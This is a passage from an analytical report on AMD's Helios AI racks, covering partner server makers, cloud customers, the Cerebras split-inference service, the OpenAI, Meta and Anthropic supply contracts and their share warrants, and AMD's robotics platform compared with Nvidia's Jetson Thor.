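AMD plans a new rack every year. The next, Helios 500, will combine MI500 GPUs with the Verano processor and new network chips code-named Como and Monza. Su said this generation would arrive in 2027, according to GamesBeat. Verano is due in the second half of that year, so complete racks are unlikely to ship before then. OpenAI already plans to use the MI500.

Helios 500 will have a larger scale-up network, with both copper and optical links. Shan and colleagues expect it to join 256 GPUs across three racks. A system that size with only copper cables and as many lanes per GPU as Helios would need 36,864 wire pairs. If each pair had a 99.99% chance of working, fewer than 3% of systems would have no faulty pairs. Optical links would change that calculation, but AMD would also have to learn to manufacture and test them.

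AMD plans to release the MI600 and a processor called Ferrara in 2028, and both will go into Helios 600. On this schedule, AMD will have about a year to apply what it learns from each rack before the next one has to ship.

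## Server makers, clouds and partner systems built on Helios

AMD does not sell finished Helios racks. It supplies the chips, the software and the design, and other companies build and sell the systems, as eWeek's *AMD and Cerebras Split AI Inference Between Helios and Wafer-Scale Chips* (2026) explains. AMD named most of these companies in its launch release:

| Work | Companies |
|---|---|
| Design the rack and supply its GPUs, CPUs, network cards and software | AMD |
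| Make the chip in the scale-up switches | Broadcom |
| Manufacture trays and racks | Sanmina, Wiwynn |
| Sell, install and support racks | Bull, HPE, Lenovo, Supermicro |
| Host racks and rent them out | Cirrascale, Humain, Microsoft, Oracle, TensorWave, Vultr |

Dell is not on AMD's July list, but in November Lisa Su included it among the server makers about to ship Helios.

Server makers sell both AMD's and Nvidia's racks, so the two companies differ mainly in how much of the rack a partner can supply. Vultr, a privately held cloud company, buys both kinds from HPE. For the Nvidia GB300 NVL72 racks, HPE (2026) advertises liquid cooling, services and deployment expertise, while the network is Nvidia's Spectrum-X. For Helios, HPE also supplies the switches that connect the GPUs inside the rack, which only Nvidia supplies for its own racks.

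A Helios buyer can get competing offers for assembly, switches and support, and can later change server maker without rewriting any software. But every version needs AMD's GPUs, so adding server makers won't increase the supply of racks when GPUs are scarce. NAND Research's *AMD Launches Helios Rack-Scale Platform, MI400 Series and Strong Partnerships* (2026) also notes that the fixed 72-GPU layout commits customers to AMD's assumptions about power, cooling and networking, which is a constraint in older data centers.

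### What the builders add

HPE was the first major server maker to adopt the Helios design, according to Tom's Hardware's *HPE adopts AMD’s Helios rack architecture for 2026 AI systems*. In December 2025, HPE promised to add a Juniper switch developed with Broadcom, software that automates much of the network's operation, and installation by a team that has built some of the largest liquid-cooled supercomputers (HPE, 2025).

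HPE says its Ethernet switch, the QFX5252, "minimizes vendor lock-in". This is fair for the switch, but the customer still depends on AMD for the GPUs. HPE may also sell the switch only for Helios. In June, Futuriom's *Vultr Picks HPE and NVIDIA for Enterprise AI Services* (2026) could not establish whether it would be available for other racks.

The switch gives HPE a good reason to support AMD's approach. *HPE’s $1.2 billion order from Vultr* (Estrada, 2026) reports that HPE expects its networking business to earn an operating margin in the mid-to-high 20s percent in fiscal 2027. Putting other companies' chips into servers usually earns a far lower margin.

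The other builders have said less about what they change. Lenovo and Supermicro already sell servers to companies of every size, so they can reach buyers that AMD's sales staff would not. Bull, a French supercomputer maker, could appeal to European governments that want a local supplier. Wiwynn, a Taiwanese manufacturer, mostly builds servers for large cloud companies, which have their own engineers and don't need a well-known brand's support.

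Sanmina has the closest ties to AMD. AMD bought the server maker ZT Systems in 2025, kept its design engineers and sold its factories to Sanmina. Some of the engineers who design AMD's racks therefore used to work with the people who build them, which should help when a design is hard to assemble.

### HPE's $1.2 billion order

On 30 September 2026, HPE announced its first Helios order, worth $1.2 billion, from Vultr. EconoTimes reports that the racks will go to data centers in the United States. HPE hasn't given a shipping schedule or said how the $1.2 billion is split among computing hardware, networking, software and services.

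NAND Research puts the reported list price of a full Helios rack at $5 million to $5.5 million. If Vultr spent the whole sum on racks at that price, it would get 218 to 240 of them, with about 16,000 to 17,000 GPUs and a maximum power draw of 54 to 59 megawatts. It would get fewer racks if the sum also covered software and services, or more if it received a discount.

The $5.5 million list price is doubtful, because NAND Research names no source for it and, in the same article, describes Helios as already shipping in July, two months too early. The price also fits poorly with AMD's claims. Bernstein estimates that a Vera Rubin rack costs $9.1 million, so at equal speed a $5.5 million Helios would do 65% more work per dollar of hardware, but AMD claims only up to 30% more tokens per dollar. The list price may leave out some of the networking, or the two estimates may cover different equipment.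 Including electricity and buildings would also reduce Helios's advantage, because they cost about the same for either rack.

Filling the order could take a while. HPE's networking orders grew 3.5 times as fast as its revenue in its third fiscal quarter. Estrada reports that Rami Rahim, who runs the business, took this as a sign that supply was limiting sales more than demand was. HPE doubled its purchase commitments for networking parts in response. But *HPE Forecasts Data Center Networking Bonanza, Inks $1.2B AMD Helios AI Rack Deal* (Burke, 2026) quotes Nalit Patel, who runs a company that resells HPE equipment, as saying that "a purchase commitment is one thing" and that the percentage of orders fulfilled is what counts. Both men were talking about networking equipment in general, but their comments are relevant to Helios because the rack can't work without its switches.

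### Clouds that host Helios

Most companies that use Helios will rent it. The cloud companies on AMD's list have disclosed very different amounts about their plans:

| Cloud | Capacity | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Not stated | From the second half of 2026; first racks online by 3 November |
| Oracle | 50,000 GPUs at first | From the third quarter of 2026; first racks online by 3 November |
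| Vultr | $1.2 billion order | No shipping date |
| Humain, TensorWave, Cirrascale | Not stated in AMD's release | Not stated in AMD's release |

Oracle's figure, announced in October 2025 for GPUs of the MI455X's generation, comes to nearly 700 racks, about three times the estimate for Vultr.

Microsoft is the most telling customer because, as SemiAnalysis reports, it skipped AMD's two previous generations. According to NAND Research, the agreement it announced on 20 July covers Helios racks for running frontier models, two new types of virtual machine with Venice processors, and wider use of AMD's Pensando network processors in Azure. Microsoft's return suggests that it now finds AMD's hardware and software good enough for demanding work, but it could also mean that Microsoft needs every accelerator it can get. Without a stated capacity, it's hard to tell which reason matters more.

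Humain, an AI company backed by the Saudi state, and the smaller American cloud providers TensorWave and Cirrascale widen AMD's range of customers. But a mention in a launch release could mean one test rack or hundreds.

Cloud companies that publicly support AMD still buy from Nvidia. At AMD's conference, Kevin Cochrane of Vultr argued that open stacks and a close partnership with AMD give his company a lasting advantage, according to SiliconANGLE's *Vultr bets on AMD and open stacks to win cloud AI infrastructure* (2026). Five weeks earlier, Vultr had announced that it was buying Nvidia racks. For a cloud company, part of being open is that it can offer whichever chip a customer wants.

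### From a rack to a served model

A rack needs several more layers before anyone can send it a question. Some of the partner systems at the July conference had little to do with Helios. Cisco, for example, was combining its networking and security products with AMD's small Ryzen AI Halo computers, and AT&T described a telecoms model that runs on Instinct GPUs generally. Vultr's order is a better example of how the layers of a Helios service fit together:

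1. AMD supplies the GPUs, processors and network cards, and a manufacturer builds them into trays.
2. HPE adds its switches and network software and sells the result as one rack.
3. HPE's technicians connect the rack to the building's power and coolant.
4. Vultr links it to other racks and to storage, and decides which customers get which GPUs.
5. Vultr or its customer copies a model from storage into the GPUs' memory. At an assumed 50 gigabytes a second, the 594 gigabytes of Kimi K2 Thinking would take 12 seconds.
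6. A serving program such as vLLM, running on ROCm, starts the model and accepts requests.

VAST Data was AMD's storage partner at the conference. Its software combines file storage and a database, and presents data stored in different places as a single collection. Fast storage matters most after a restart, because the GPUs can't do useful work until the model weights are back in memory.

Suppose a Vultr customer's answers slow from 100 tokens a second to 60, and Vultr traces the problem to slow exchanges between GPUs. Each supplier can reasonably suspect the others, because the fault could be in AMD's GPUs or its RCCL communication library, a Broadcom chip, HPE's switch software, a cable that the manufacturer fitted badly, or vLLM, which no single company controls.

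HPE sells a "single turnkey rack" so that Vultr has one company to call when something fails. That single point of contact is a large part of what a server maker offers. HPE can replace a tray or update its own switch, but it has to refer GPU firmware faults to AMD and switch chip faults to Broadcom. Nvidia's customers may also call a server maker first, but Nvidia supplies the GPU, the switch chip and the communication library, so fewer companies have to agree on the cause of a fault.

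### Cerebras: prompts on AMD, answers on a wafer

Cerebras makes a processor from almost an entire silicon wafer, the disc that manufacturers normally cut into dozens of chips. It keeps a model's weights in SRAM, a very fast memory on the processor. SiliconANGLE (2026) gives the bandwidth of the current version, the WSE-3, as 27 petabytes a second, about 16 times that of all the HBM in a Helios rack. This suits decode, which rereads the weights for every token. But each wafer has only tens of gigabytes of SRAM, so a trillion-weight model must be spread across many wafers.

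On 23 July, the two companies announced that Helios would handle prefill and Cerebras would handle decode, with the service due on Cerebras's own cloud in the second half of 2026 (AMD (2026)). Cerebras began offering the split service in November. Talpade (2026), in *Cerebras launches disaggregated inference*, describes its parts, which handle a request in this order:

1. A routing program receives the request and chooses a group of GPUs and a Cerebras system with room for it.
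2. The GPUs process the prompt with vLLM or SGLang and build its key-value cache.
3. Software called KV Portal sends the cache to the Cerebras system by RDMA, straight from one machine's memory to the other's.
4. The Cerebras system generates the answer token by token, and the user receives it.

Each side keeps its own copy of the model, so the weights don't have to be sent, but the cache does, and it can be large. The earlier estimate for a typical coding-agent request was 5 gigabytes, which takes at least 50 milliseconds to send over one 800-gigabit connection. At an assumed 1,000 tokens a second, a typical 396-token answer takes 0.4 seconds, and the transfer would add about an eighth to that time. The same delay would be barely noticeable at ordinary GPU speeds.

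There are two pieces of evidence for the benefit, and both give a factor of five:

| | July 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Type of evidence | Company model | Company measurement |
| AI model | Kimi K2.6, a trillion weights | GPT-OSS-120B, about 120 billion weights |
| Hardware for prefill | Helios | "AMD Instinct GPUs" |
| Compared with | Cerebras hardware alone | Cerebras hardware alone |
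| Result | Up to 5 times the tokens per second per watt | 5 times the throughput per megawatt |

The November result is much stronger because it comes from a service with real users, but it covers only one model on one shared endpoint, over about four hours on 14 November. Talpade reports no slowdown in users' answers.

The measurement probably did not come from a Helios rack. Talpade never mentions Helios, and Cerebras was not among the five customers that Su said had brought Helios racks online by early November. GPT-OSS-120B also fits on a single GPU, so Cerebras did not need 72 linked GPUs. The measurement supports the idea of splitting the work between AMD's GPUs and Cerebras's wafers, but the figure for Helios is still a projection.

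A fivefold gain also implies that the wafers had been spending most of their time on prompts. If a wafer spends 80% of its time on prompts, moving that work to the GPUs leaves it five times as much time for decode. If the GPUs add a fifth to total power use, the wafer must have been spending about 83% of its time on prompts to reach the same gain per megawatt, unless decode also became more efficient. For a service with short prompts and long answers, where prompts take up half the wafer's time, the gain would be less than twofold.

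The comparison with Cerebras hardware alone tests whether adding GPUs to that hardware helps. An operator who already has Helios would need a comparison with Helios running both phases to decide whether to add wafers. eWeek made a similar objection to the July projection and noted that neither company had published prices. Wafers would almost certainly make each answer faster, but it is unknown whether they would also produce more tokens per watt or per dollar than the GPUs.

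The split between GPUs and wafers also has to match the workload. If an operator buys enough GPUs for prompts of 10,000 tokens and customers start sending 20,000, prompts queue up and the wafers sit idle. In March, when Cerebras announced a similar arrangement with Amazon, its product marketing director James Wang wrote that "disaggregated is ideal when you have large, stable workloads", as SiliconANGLE reported. He said most customers have a mix.

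Prefill is an odd use of AMD's flagship rack, because the MI455X's main advantage over Rubin is its memory and prefill depends mostly on arithmetic. Nvidia once planned a cheaper chip for this phase, the Rubin CPX, which used ordinary graphics memory instead of HBM and left decode to the standard Rubin GPU. Tom's Hardware describes the AMD and Cerebras system as the same idea in reverse, with the specialized chip handling decode instead of prefill. Nvidia canceled the CPX, but the reasoning behind it suggests that an operator who needs GPUs only to process prompts could use something cheaper than Helios.

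Cerebras plans to use split inference across hundreds of megawatts by the end of 2027, in its own cloud and at its partners' sites. AMD's share is uncertain because Cerebras lets partners choose their own prefill hardware, and Amazon uses its own Trainium chips.

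## The OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic contracts

OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic have agreements with AMD for up to 14 gigawatts of GPUs in total, but they are required to buy much less. OpenAI and Meta have each committed to one gigawatt. Buyers of this size measure orders in gigawatts because electricity supply often limits how many racks they can run.

The OpenAI terms below come from AMD's *Form 8-K* (2025), and the Meta terms come from its *Form 8-K* (2026). American public companies file this form to report important events. The Anthropic terms come from AMD's launch release and NAND Research.

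| | OpenAI | Meta | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 5 October 2025 | 23 February 2026 | 22 July 2026 |
| Size | 6 GW | 6 GW | Up to 2 GW |
| Binding part | First 1 GW | First "gigawatt equivalent" | Not stated |
| First chips | MI450 series, which includes the MI455X | Custom version of the MI455X | MI455X |
| Planned start | Second half of 2026 | Second half of 2026 | First half of 2027 |
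| Share arrangement | Right to buy 160 million AMD shares | Right to buy 160 million AMD shares | AMD invests up to $5 billion in Anthropic |

AMD's law firm, Latham & Watkins, gave the starting dates for the agreements with OpenAI (Latham & Watkins, 2025) and Meta. It describes Meta's agreement as covering several generations of chips, and OpenAI's does too. Both companies can therefore see how the first racks perform, and what the MI500 offers, before they decide on the other five gigawatts.

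Adding up AMD's announced customer deals may count some racks twice. Purchases that other companies make for OpenAI count toward OpenAI's six gigawatts, and Shan and colleagues believe that OpenAI will be the main user of Microsoft's Helios racks.

### A gigawatt in racks

A Helios rack draws up to 246 kilowatts, or about 275 with cooling and electrical losses. On that assumption:

1,000,000 kilowatts ÷ 275 kilowatts = about 3,640 racks, or 262,000 GPUs

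Six gigawatts would be about 21,800 racks, and Anthropic's two gigawatts would be about 7,300. If the contracts count only the power of the racks themselves, a gigawatt would be about 4,070 racks, 12% more than these figures assume. AMD has not published how the contracts define a gigawatt. Later racks will probably draw more power, so the same number of gigawatts would cover fewer of them.

The calculation doesn't work for Meta's custom chip, which has half the compute dies and should use much less power. This may be why Meta's contract refers to a "gigawatt equivalent".

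To install all 12 gigawatts before the share rights expire in October 2030 and February 2031, OpenAI and Meta would together need to take about 3 gigawatts a year. An analyst on AMD's November results call estimated roughly that much for all of AMD's customers in 2027.

### How the warrants work

A warrant is a right to buy a company's shares at a fixed price. OpenAI and Meta each have one for up to 160 million AMD shares at one cent per share. They receive the shares in blocks, called tranches, and have to meet several conditions for each:

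1. **Purchases.** OpenAI earns its first tranche when AMD has delivered one gigawatt, and Meta when AMD has shipped one. The last tranche requires six.
2. **Share price.** AMD's shares must reach a target, which rises to $600 for the last tranche.
3. **Use of the hardware.** The customer must meet further technical and commercial conditions.
4. **Time.** OpenAI must exercise its warrant by 5 October 2030, and Meta by 23 February 2031.

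AMD has kept the details of the first three conditions confidential. It redacted the whole vesting schedule and the list of exercise conditions from the OpenAI warrant it filed, so outsiders don't know how many shares come with each gigawatt, or any price target except the last. OpenAI forfeits any unearned shares if AMD ends the supply agreement because OpenAI breached it.

The one-cent price is almost negligible, and OpenAI can cover it by giving up a few shares instead of cash. With AMD at $600, it would give up about 2,700 of its 160 million shares.

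AMD's shares have traded above $600 in 2026, according to Insider Monkey's *AMD Crossed $600, So Does Meta Get 160 Million AMD Shares*, but closed at about $484 on 3 November. A high share price is not enough, because neither customer is close to six gigawatts. International Business Times' *The Deal With Meta & OpenAI Just Cost AMD $1.1 Billion* (2026) reports that neither had earned any shares by 26 September.

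### Can the warrants return 105% of the cost?

Shan and colleagues describe the warrants as a rebate of up to 105%. A customer that bought all six gigawatts and received all its shares at $600 would, on this account, get back everything it had paid AMD plus 5%. SemiAnalysis shows its calculation only to paying subscribers, but the value of the shares is easy to work out:

160 million shares × $600 = $96 billion

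This equals 105% of the purchase cost if six gigawatts cost $91 billion, or $15.2 billion per gigawatt. Estimates of the real price vary widely. In February, AMD's finance chief, Jean Hu, said the Meta deal would bring in "significant double-digit billions of dollars per gigawatt" (MarketBeat). Fortune (2026) put the deal at up to $100 billion, while *AMD:s AI-avtal kostar över en miljard dollar* (Colliander, 2026) cites a Reuters figure of up to $60 billion over five years. The last two rows of the table use $5.25 million, the midpoint of the reported list price range for a Helios rack, and the $7 million assumed earlier.

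| Basis for the price | Cost per gigawatt | Cost of 6 GW | Value of shares at $600, relative to cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters' total for Meta | $10.0 billion | $60 billion | 160% |
| Price that gives 105% | $15.2 billion | $91 billion | 105% |
| Fortune's total for Meta | $16.7 billion | $100 billion | 96% |
| $5.25 million per rack | $19.1 billion | $115 billion | 84% |
| $7 million per rack | $25.5 billion | $153 billion | 63% |

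SemiAnalysis's figure is plausible, but a small change in the price moves it well above or below 100%. The 160% estimate is probably too high, because $10 billion a gigawatt barely fits Hu's description. Estimates based on rack prices may be too low, since server makers and Broadcom receive part of what a customer pays for a rack.

Even a 105% rebate would not make the racks free. The customer pays for the hardware first and gets the last shares years later. If the payments come an average of two years before the shares, and the customer's cost of capital is 10% a year, the $96 billion in shares is worth $79 billion at the time of payment, or 87% of the $91 billion cost. The customer also has to pay for buildings and electricity. If it stops buying after the first gigawatt, it gets only the first tranche of shares.

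The rebate has no upper limit, however. At $700 a share, the same warrant would be worth $112 billion.

### What the warrants cost AMD's shareholders

AMD's existing shareholders pay for the rebate through dilution. The company has about 1.64 billion shares, and the two warrants could add 320 million, for which AMD would receive at most $3.2 million. OpenAI and Meta would then own about 16% of AMD, and an investor who owns 1% today would own 0.84%.

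That investor could still come out ahead. At $600 a share, with all the new shares issued, AMD would be worth $1,176 billion, of which existing shareholders would own $984 billion. They gain if AMD would have been worth less than $984 billion without the two contracts, so the contracts have to make the whole company about 20% more valuable.

The price targets give shareholders some protection, because OpenAI and Meta get the last shares only if AMD's share price rises enough. But strong sales of server CPUs could push the price to $600 even if the GPU contracts added little.

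The warrants also affect AMD's reported revenue. Under US accounting rules, a company that gives shares to a customer as a purchase incentive generally deducts their value from revenue, as it would a discount. If AMD ships $10 billion of racks, and the shares that go with them were worth $1 billion when it granted the warrant, it collects $10 billion in cash but reports $9 billion in revenue. AMD and OpenAI agreed to treat the warrant as a "sales discount or allowance" for tax as well.

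The rules generally fix that deduction at the value on the day of the grant. If the warrants later become more valuable, the increase can appear as a separate charge against profit. AMD first reported such a charge in November 2026, of $1.1 billion, or 66 cents a share. The charge contributed to the gap between AMD's official profit of $1.46 a share and its adjusted profit of $2.09. It is unclear how much AMD has deducted from revenue so far.

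Eastmoney's *AI算力爆发！AMD财报会* (2026) reports that the accounting was a main topic of the November results call. It notes that the revaluation doesn't affect AMD's adjusted results or free cash flow, so investors who look only at those measures will miss it. Colliander reports that Hu expects the quarterly revaluations to grow, and that AMD will give more information in 2027 about when it will start issuing shares. The charge depends mainly on AMD's share price and grows when the price rises.

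### AMD's investments in Anthropic and Meta

AMD is investing up to $5 billion in Anthropic in return for a stake in the company. Anthropic has no known warrant. Shan and colleagues include Anthropic when they introduce their analysis of equity-based rebates, but apply the 105% figure only to OpenAI and Meta.

Anthropic's arrangement is much smaller relative to its order. At $19.1 billion a gigawatt, two gigawatts would cost about $38 billion, and AMD's $5 billion investment would be 13% of that. The investment also differs from an ordinary discount because AMD loses nothing if Anthropic's value holds up. But Anthropic can spend the money before it has earned any rebate, and $5 billion would buy about 950 racks at list price.

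AMD also became an investor in Meta in October. *AMD to invest $1bn in Meta as its Helios racks start running* (Dina, 2026) reports that AMD would put $1 billion into Meta's share offering, after Nvidia had put in $3 billion. AMD will own a small part of Meta, while Meta has the right to about 8% of AMD. The sum is small for a company of Meta's size, so it can't explain Meta's order. AMD may be investing mainly to stay on good terms with a customer that Nvidia is also trying to win.

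### Meta's smaller version of the MI455X

Most of Meta's order is for a cut-down MI455X, according to Shan and colleagues. It has four compute dies instead of eight and six stacks of memory instead of 12. The stacks are also shorter, with eight layers instead of 12, so the chip has only a third of the standard capacity:

6 stacks × 24 gigabytes = 144 gigabytes, compared with 432

Shan and colleagues say Meta's infrastructure teams chose this version for recommendation systems, the models that select posts, videos and ads for each user. These models look up stored data about people and content in very large tables and often do fairly little arithmetic with it. CPUs prepare much of the data and can hold tables that don't fit in GPU memory. Halving the GPU provides more CPU capacity for each unit of GPU computing. Nvidia made Ariel, a version of its GB200 rack for Meta, with the same aim.

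Meta's design is poorly suited to large language models. Kimi K2 Thinking's weights take up 594 gigabytes, which would require at least five of Meta's chips but only two standard ones. Nvidia's Rubin has twice the memory of Meta's version and nearly twice the FP4 speed.

According to Shan and colleagues, Meta's infrastructure teams made the decision before the company set up TBD Lab, which develops its most advanced models. The lab reportedly has no interest in the system and would much rather have Rubin. Shan and colleagues expect this to hurt AMD's sales to Meta badly, and they urge AMD to persuade the lab to use the standard chip. Their account relies on unnamed sources, but the chip's dimensions alone make the lab's reported preference believable.

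AMD has confirmed that Meta's first gigawatt will use a custom GPU but presents this as an advantage because the chip is "optimized for Meta's workloads". Neither company appears to have answered the criticism publicly. Shan and colleagues say Mark Zuckerberg began exploring changes to Meta's infrastructure strategy after their earlier article on the subject.

Meta could still use the smaller chip for some generative AI. A commentator in Tom's Hardware expected AMD's hardware to handle everyday requests such as image editing and sticker generation, which need smaller models. The chip also has little effect on most of the contract. The agreement covers later generations, so Meta can probably order standard racks after the first gigawatt if it wants them.

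### Is this circular financing?

Built In's *Meta and AMD Announce New AI Infrastructure Deal Worth Billions* places the Meta deal in a series of "circular financing arrangements", in which AI companies invest in one another and buy from one another. With a warrant, the circle could work like this:

1. AMD promises OpenAI shares if it buys GPUs.
2. OpenAI's order raises investors' expectations, and AMD's share price goes up.
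3. The higher price makes the promised shares more valuable.
4. OpenAI earns some of the shares and sells them to pay for more GPUs.

There is some evidence for the second step. Fortune reports that AMD's shares rose more than 9% before the market opened on the day it announced the Meta deal. The circle also works in reverse. If demand for AI fell, AMD's share price would probably fall too, and its customers would lose a source of money just when they needed it most.

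RTÉ noted in October 2025, when OpenAI signed the deal, that it was unclear how the company would fund it. OpenAI's revenue was about $4.3 billion in the first half of that year, and a single gigawatt costs more than four times that at list price. Those figures are old, but a share rebate matters to a company that needs outside money to buy GPUs.

Unlike a loan or a cash investment, the warrants give OpenAI and Meta nothing until AMD has delivered a gigawatt of hardware. They must pay AMD cash for that gigawatt, using money from elsewhere. The criticism that the deals are circular applies more to AMD's investment in Anthropic, because Anthropic can spend that money on AMD hardware, returning it to AMD as revenue.

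AMD also had good reasons to pay for large early customers. Its software lagged Nvidia's, it had never built a rack, and suppliers reserve memory and chip production for companies that can show firm orders. Meta had begun testing its workloads on Helios racks by the July launch, and OpenAI is working with AMD to tune software for them, which should also improve the rack for other customers. In the warrant, AMD calls the shares a "material inducement" for OpenAI to sign, so it did not expect the hardware alone to win the order on the same terms.

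Whether AMD paid too much is harder to judge. In November it said demand exceeded supply, which suggests it could now sell its racks with a much smaller incentive. But some of that demand may exist because OpenAI and Meta signed first. Other suppliers have made similar offers. According to Colliander, Cerebras gave OpenAI warrants in return for a $20 billion commitment, and Marvell gave Google the right to buy $12.2 billion of its shares.

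Bob O'Donnell of Technalysis Research told Reuters that the incentives mattered for some of AMD's sales, but pent-up demand for a serious alternative to Nvidia mattered more. Orders from companies without warrants are the best test of this. Shan and colleagues believe Microsoft's racks are mostly for OpenAI, which would weaken its orders as evidence. Vultr's $1.2 billion order is better evidence because Vultr has no known share arrangement with AMD, but at list price it amounts to about 230 racks, or 1% of what OpenAI's full six gigawatts would require.

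## The robotics platform and its partner network

At the July launch, AMD also entered the market for robot computers, a far smaller business than its data-center contracts. Robot makers have long used AMD's chips to read sensors, run safety systems and control motors. AMD now also wants to supply the computer that interprets camera images and decides what the robot should do. Nvidia's Jetson computers already do this job in many robots.

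AMD (2026) announced the following products, each built on the one before:

- The Ryzen AI Embedded X100 is a processor with up to 16 CPU cores, a GPU and a neural processing unit (NPU), a low-power circuit for running AI models.
- The Kria AI module is a board 12 centimeters square that holds the processor and its memory. Robot makers plug it into their own electronics.
- The Kria AI Robotics Developer Platform is a boxed computer for engineers who are designing a robot. It adds a second board with connectors for cameras and motors, and a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after it leaves the factory.

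ServeTheHome's *AMD’s Physical AI Plans Come Into Focus* (2026) identifies the X100 as Strix Halo, a chip AMD already sells for mini PCs and workstations as Ryzen AI Max. For the X100, AMD qualified the chip for industrial temperatures and changed its firmware to favor predictable response over maximum throughput. AMD also offers the X100 under a ten-year supply program, which suits factory machines that stay in production much longer than laptops.

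### From camera image to motor command

Suppose a person steps in front of a warehouse robot. On the developer platform, the work could go through these steps:

1. **Camera input.** The FPGA receives the image, records when it arrived, and matches it with readings from other sensors taken at the same moment.
2. **Perception.** The GPU runs a vision model that finds the person. It suits this step because the model repeats the same calculations across the whole image. The NPU can run a smaller detector all the time on less power.
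3. **Planning.** The CPU works out a path around the person, a task with many branches and conditions. In some robots, a vision-language-action (VLA) model on the GPU does part of this by turning images and an instruction directly into movements.
4. **Control.** The CPU compares the robot's actual motion with the plan and calculates a correction.
5. **Motor command.** The correction goes out over EtherCAT, an industrial network, or CAN-FD, a type of network common in cars. Electronics at the motor turn it into current.

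AMD's specifications don't show which connectors run through the FPGA, so the first and last steps may work differently. But AMD described the same general division at a briefing in Japan, with AI in the processor's shared memory and real-time control on the FPGA, according to TECH+'s *AMDが描くフィジカルAI戦略、Ryzen EmbeddedとFPGAで実現するAI処理とリアルタイム制御* (2026).

These steps run at very different speeds. AMD says the X100 makes 8,000 control decisions a second, or one every 125 microseconds, while a VLA model takes up to 100 milliseconds per decision. The controller makes up to 800 decisions in that time. A robot moving at 2 meters a second travels 20 centimeters in 100 milliseconds, but only a quarter of a millimeter between control decisions.

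AMD says the chip runs motion control and the VLA model "simultaneously", but its footnote cites a separate benchmark for each. One ran a Bosch Rexroth motion controller on the CPU, and the other measured the VLA model's delay on the GPU. They don't establish that the controller stays on time while the GPU is busy, which is uncertain because the CPU and GPU share memory.

### Why an FPGA keeps time

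The time a control program takes on a CPU varies slightly from run to run, because the program may have to wait for data from memory or the operating system may switch to another task. ServeTheHome reports that the X100 responds to an urgent signal within 7 microseconds under Linux, about 6% of a 125-microsecond control cycle. For stricter timing, AMD offers a hypervisor that can keep the control program separate from other software.

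On an FPGA, engineers build each task as its own circuit, so other tasks can't delay it. If the circuit has 400 steps and completes 200 million steps a second, the result arrives after 2 microseconds every time. However, each task takes up part of the chip, and circuits are harder to design than software. An FPGA therefore suits small, fixed jobs such as timing sensor readings or checking an emergency stop, while large AI models belong on the GPU.

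Only the developer platform includes the FPGA. AMD's Kria modules from 2022 had programmable logic in their main chip, but the new module does not. A company that designs a robot on the developer platform will have to add an FPGA, which AMD also sells, to its own board to get the same timing. Zhidongxi's *人形机器人全身的算力，都被AMD承包了* (2026) describes AMD's plan for a humanoid robot, with Kria AI as the brain and other AMD chips in the spine, joints and sensors.

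### Compute, power and price against Jetson Thor

Nvidia's closest product is the Jetson T5000, a module from its Thor generation. The table's peak specifications come from AMD and the software company Fixstars, and its prices come from Notebookcheck's *Nvidia quietly increases Jetson prices by up to 101%*. The 260 teraflops figure is an estimate.

| | AMD X199, the fastest X100 | Nvidia Jetson T5000 |
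|---|---|---|
| CPU | 16 cores, 32 threads | 14 cores, 14 threads |
| Advertised GPU speed | 60 teraflops, FP16 | 2,070 teraflops, sparse FP4 |
| GPU speed in dense FP16 | 60 teraflops | About 260 teraflops |
| Memory | 64 or 128 GB on the developer platform | 128 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | Up to 273 GB/s | 273 GB/s |
| Power | 45 to 120 W in AMD's tests | 40 to 130 W |
| Module price | Not published | $4,999 each for 1,000 or more |
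| Developer kit price | Not published | $5,499 |

If Nvidia's speed halves without sparsity, and halves again each time the numbers double in length, the X199 has less than a quarter of the T5000's speed in 16-bit AI arithmetic. ServeTheHome doubts AMD's claim to be ahead of Nvidia's best module, because the X100's GPU lacks tensor cores, which are dedicated matrix units. A reader commented on the article that the GPU does have matrix instructions, but these don't close the gap, since AMD's peak of 60 teraflops should already include them.

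The two chips should be much closer when a model generates text, because memory bandwidth limits that work. A model with 31 billion weights takes up 15.5 gigabytes at 4 bits each, so either chip could read it about 18 times a second, generating one token each time. Nvidia's advantage should appear mainly in processing images and long prompts.

AMD's choice of comparisons fits this pattern. It compares the X100 with Thor on CPU work. But AMD's *Leadership Performance and Integration for Real-World, Mixed Workloads* uses the Jetson AGX Orin, from the generation before Thor, to compare speed on five robot AI models. If the X100 had beaten Thor on those models, AMD would probably have said so.

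AMD claims up to three times the T5000's peak speed in 32-bit arithmetic, which is useful for processing radar or ultrasound signals. It also argues that timing matters more than peak speed, and HotHardware reports that robotics developers agreed in a survey by AMD.

For harsh environments, AMD's *From Benchmarks to Behavior* (2026) lists ten years of continuous operation for the X100 and five for Nvidia's T5000. It lists maximum temperatures of 105°C for some X100 models and 80°C for the T5000. The temperatures aren't directly comparable, because AMD's applies inside the chip and Nvidia's applies to the plate that carries heat away from it.

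Notebookcheck reported the day before AMD's launch that the price of Nvidia's T5000 had risen by 67% and that of the developer kit by 57%, probably because of memory costs. JetsonHacks' *August 2026 Newsletter* (2026) lists the same new price for the kit. The increases gave AMD a chance to compete on price, but its module uses the same type of memory, so AMD and its partners face the same costs.

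Nvidia also plans a smaller rival, the Jetson T3000, for the first quarter of 2027. The company says it will run language and vision models about as fast as the T5000 at roughly half the size and power. It will have only 32 gigabytes of memory, which should make it cheaper. A robot maker that doesn't need 128 gigabytes may therefore have little reason to choose AMD for AI speed alone.

### Software and simulation

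Nvidia's larger advantage is software. Its Isaac tools let developers train and test robots in simulation, and the company also supplies ready-made robot models such as GR00T. NVIDIA (2025) counted over 2 million developers using its robotics software.

AMD had been working on its Robotics Software Suite for only about nine months at launch, according to ServeTheHome. The suite combines ROCm with ROS 2, an open framework that many robot makers already use. Companies whose code relies mostly on ROS 2 can therefore switch more easily than those that built on Isaac.

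AMD says its conversion tool preserves an average of 75% of existing CUDA code. AMD tested the tool on 15 sample programs totaling 1,199 lines, about 80 lines each. Real robot software is far larger, and converting the remaining quarter could take most of the effort if it includes calls to Nvidia's own libraries.

### The forklift benchmark

The best public test models a forklift that moves pallets through a large warehouse. It runs all of the robot's software at once, with nine streams of sensor data and a 31-billion-parameter model that looks for hazards. Macenski, in *[Nav2] Open Navigation's Robotics Workload Benchmark Release*, describes it as open source, so anyone can repeat it on their own hardware.

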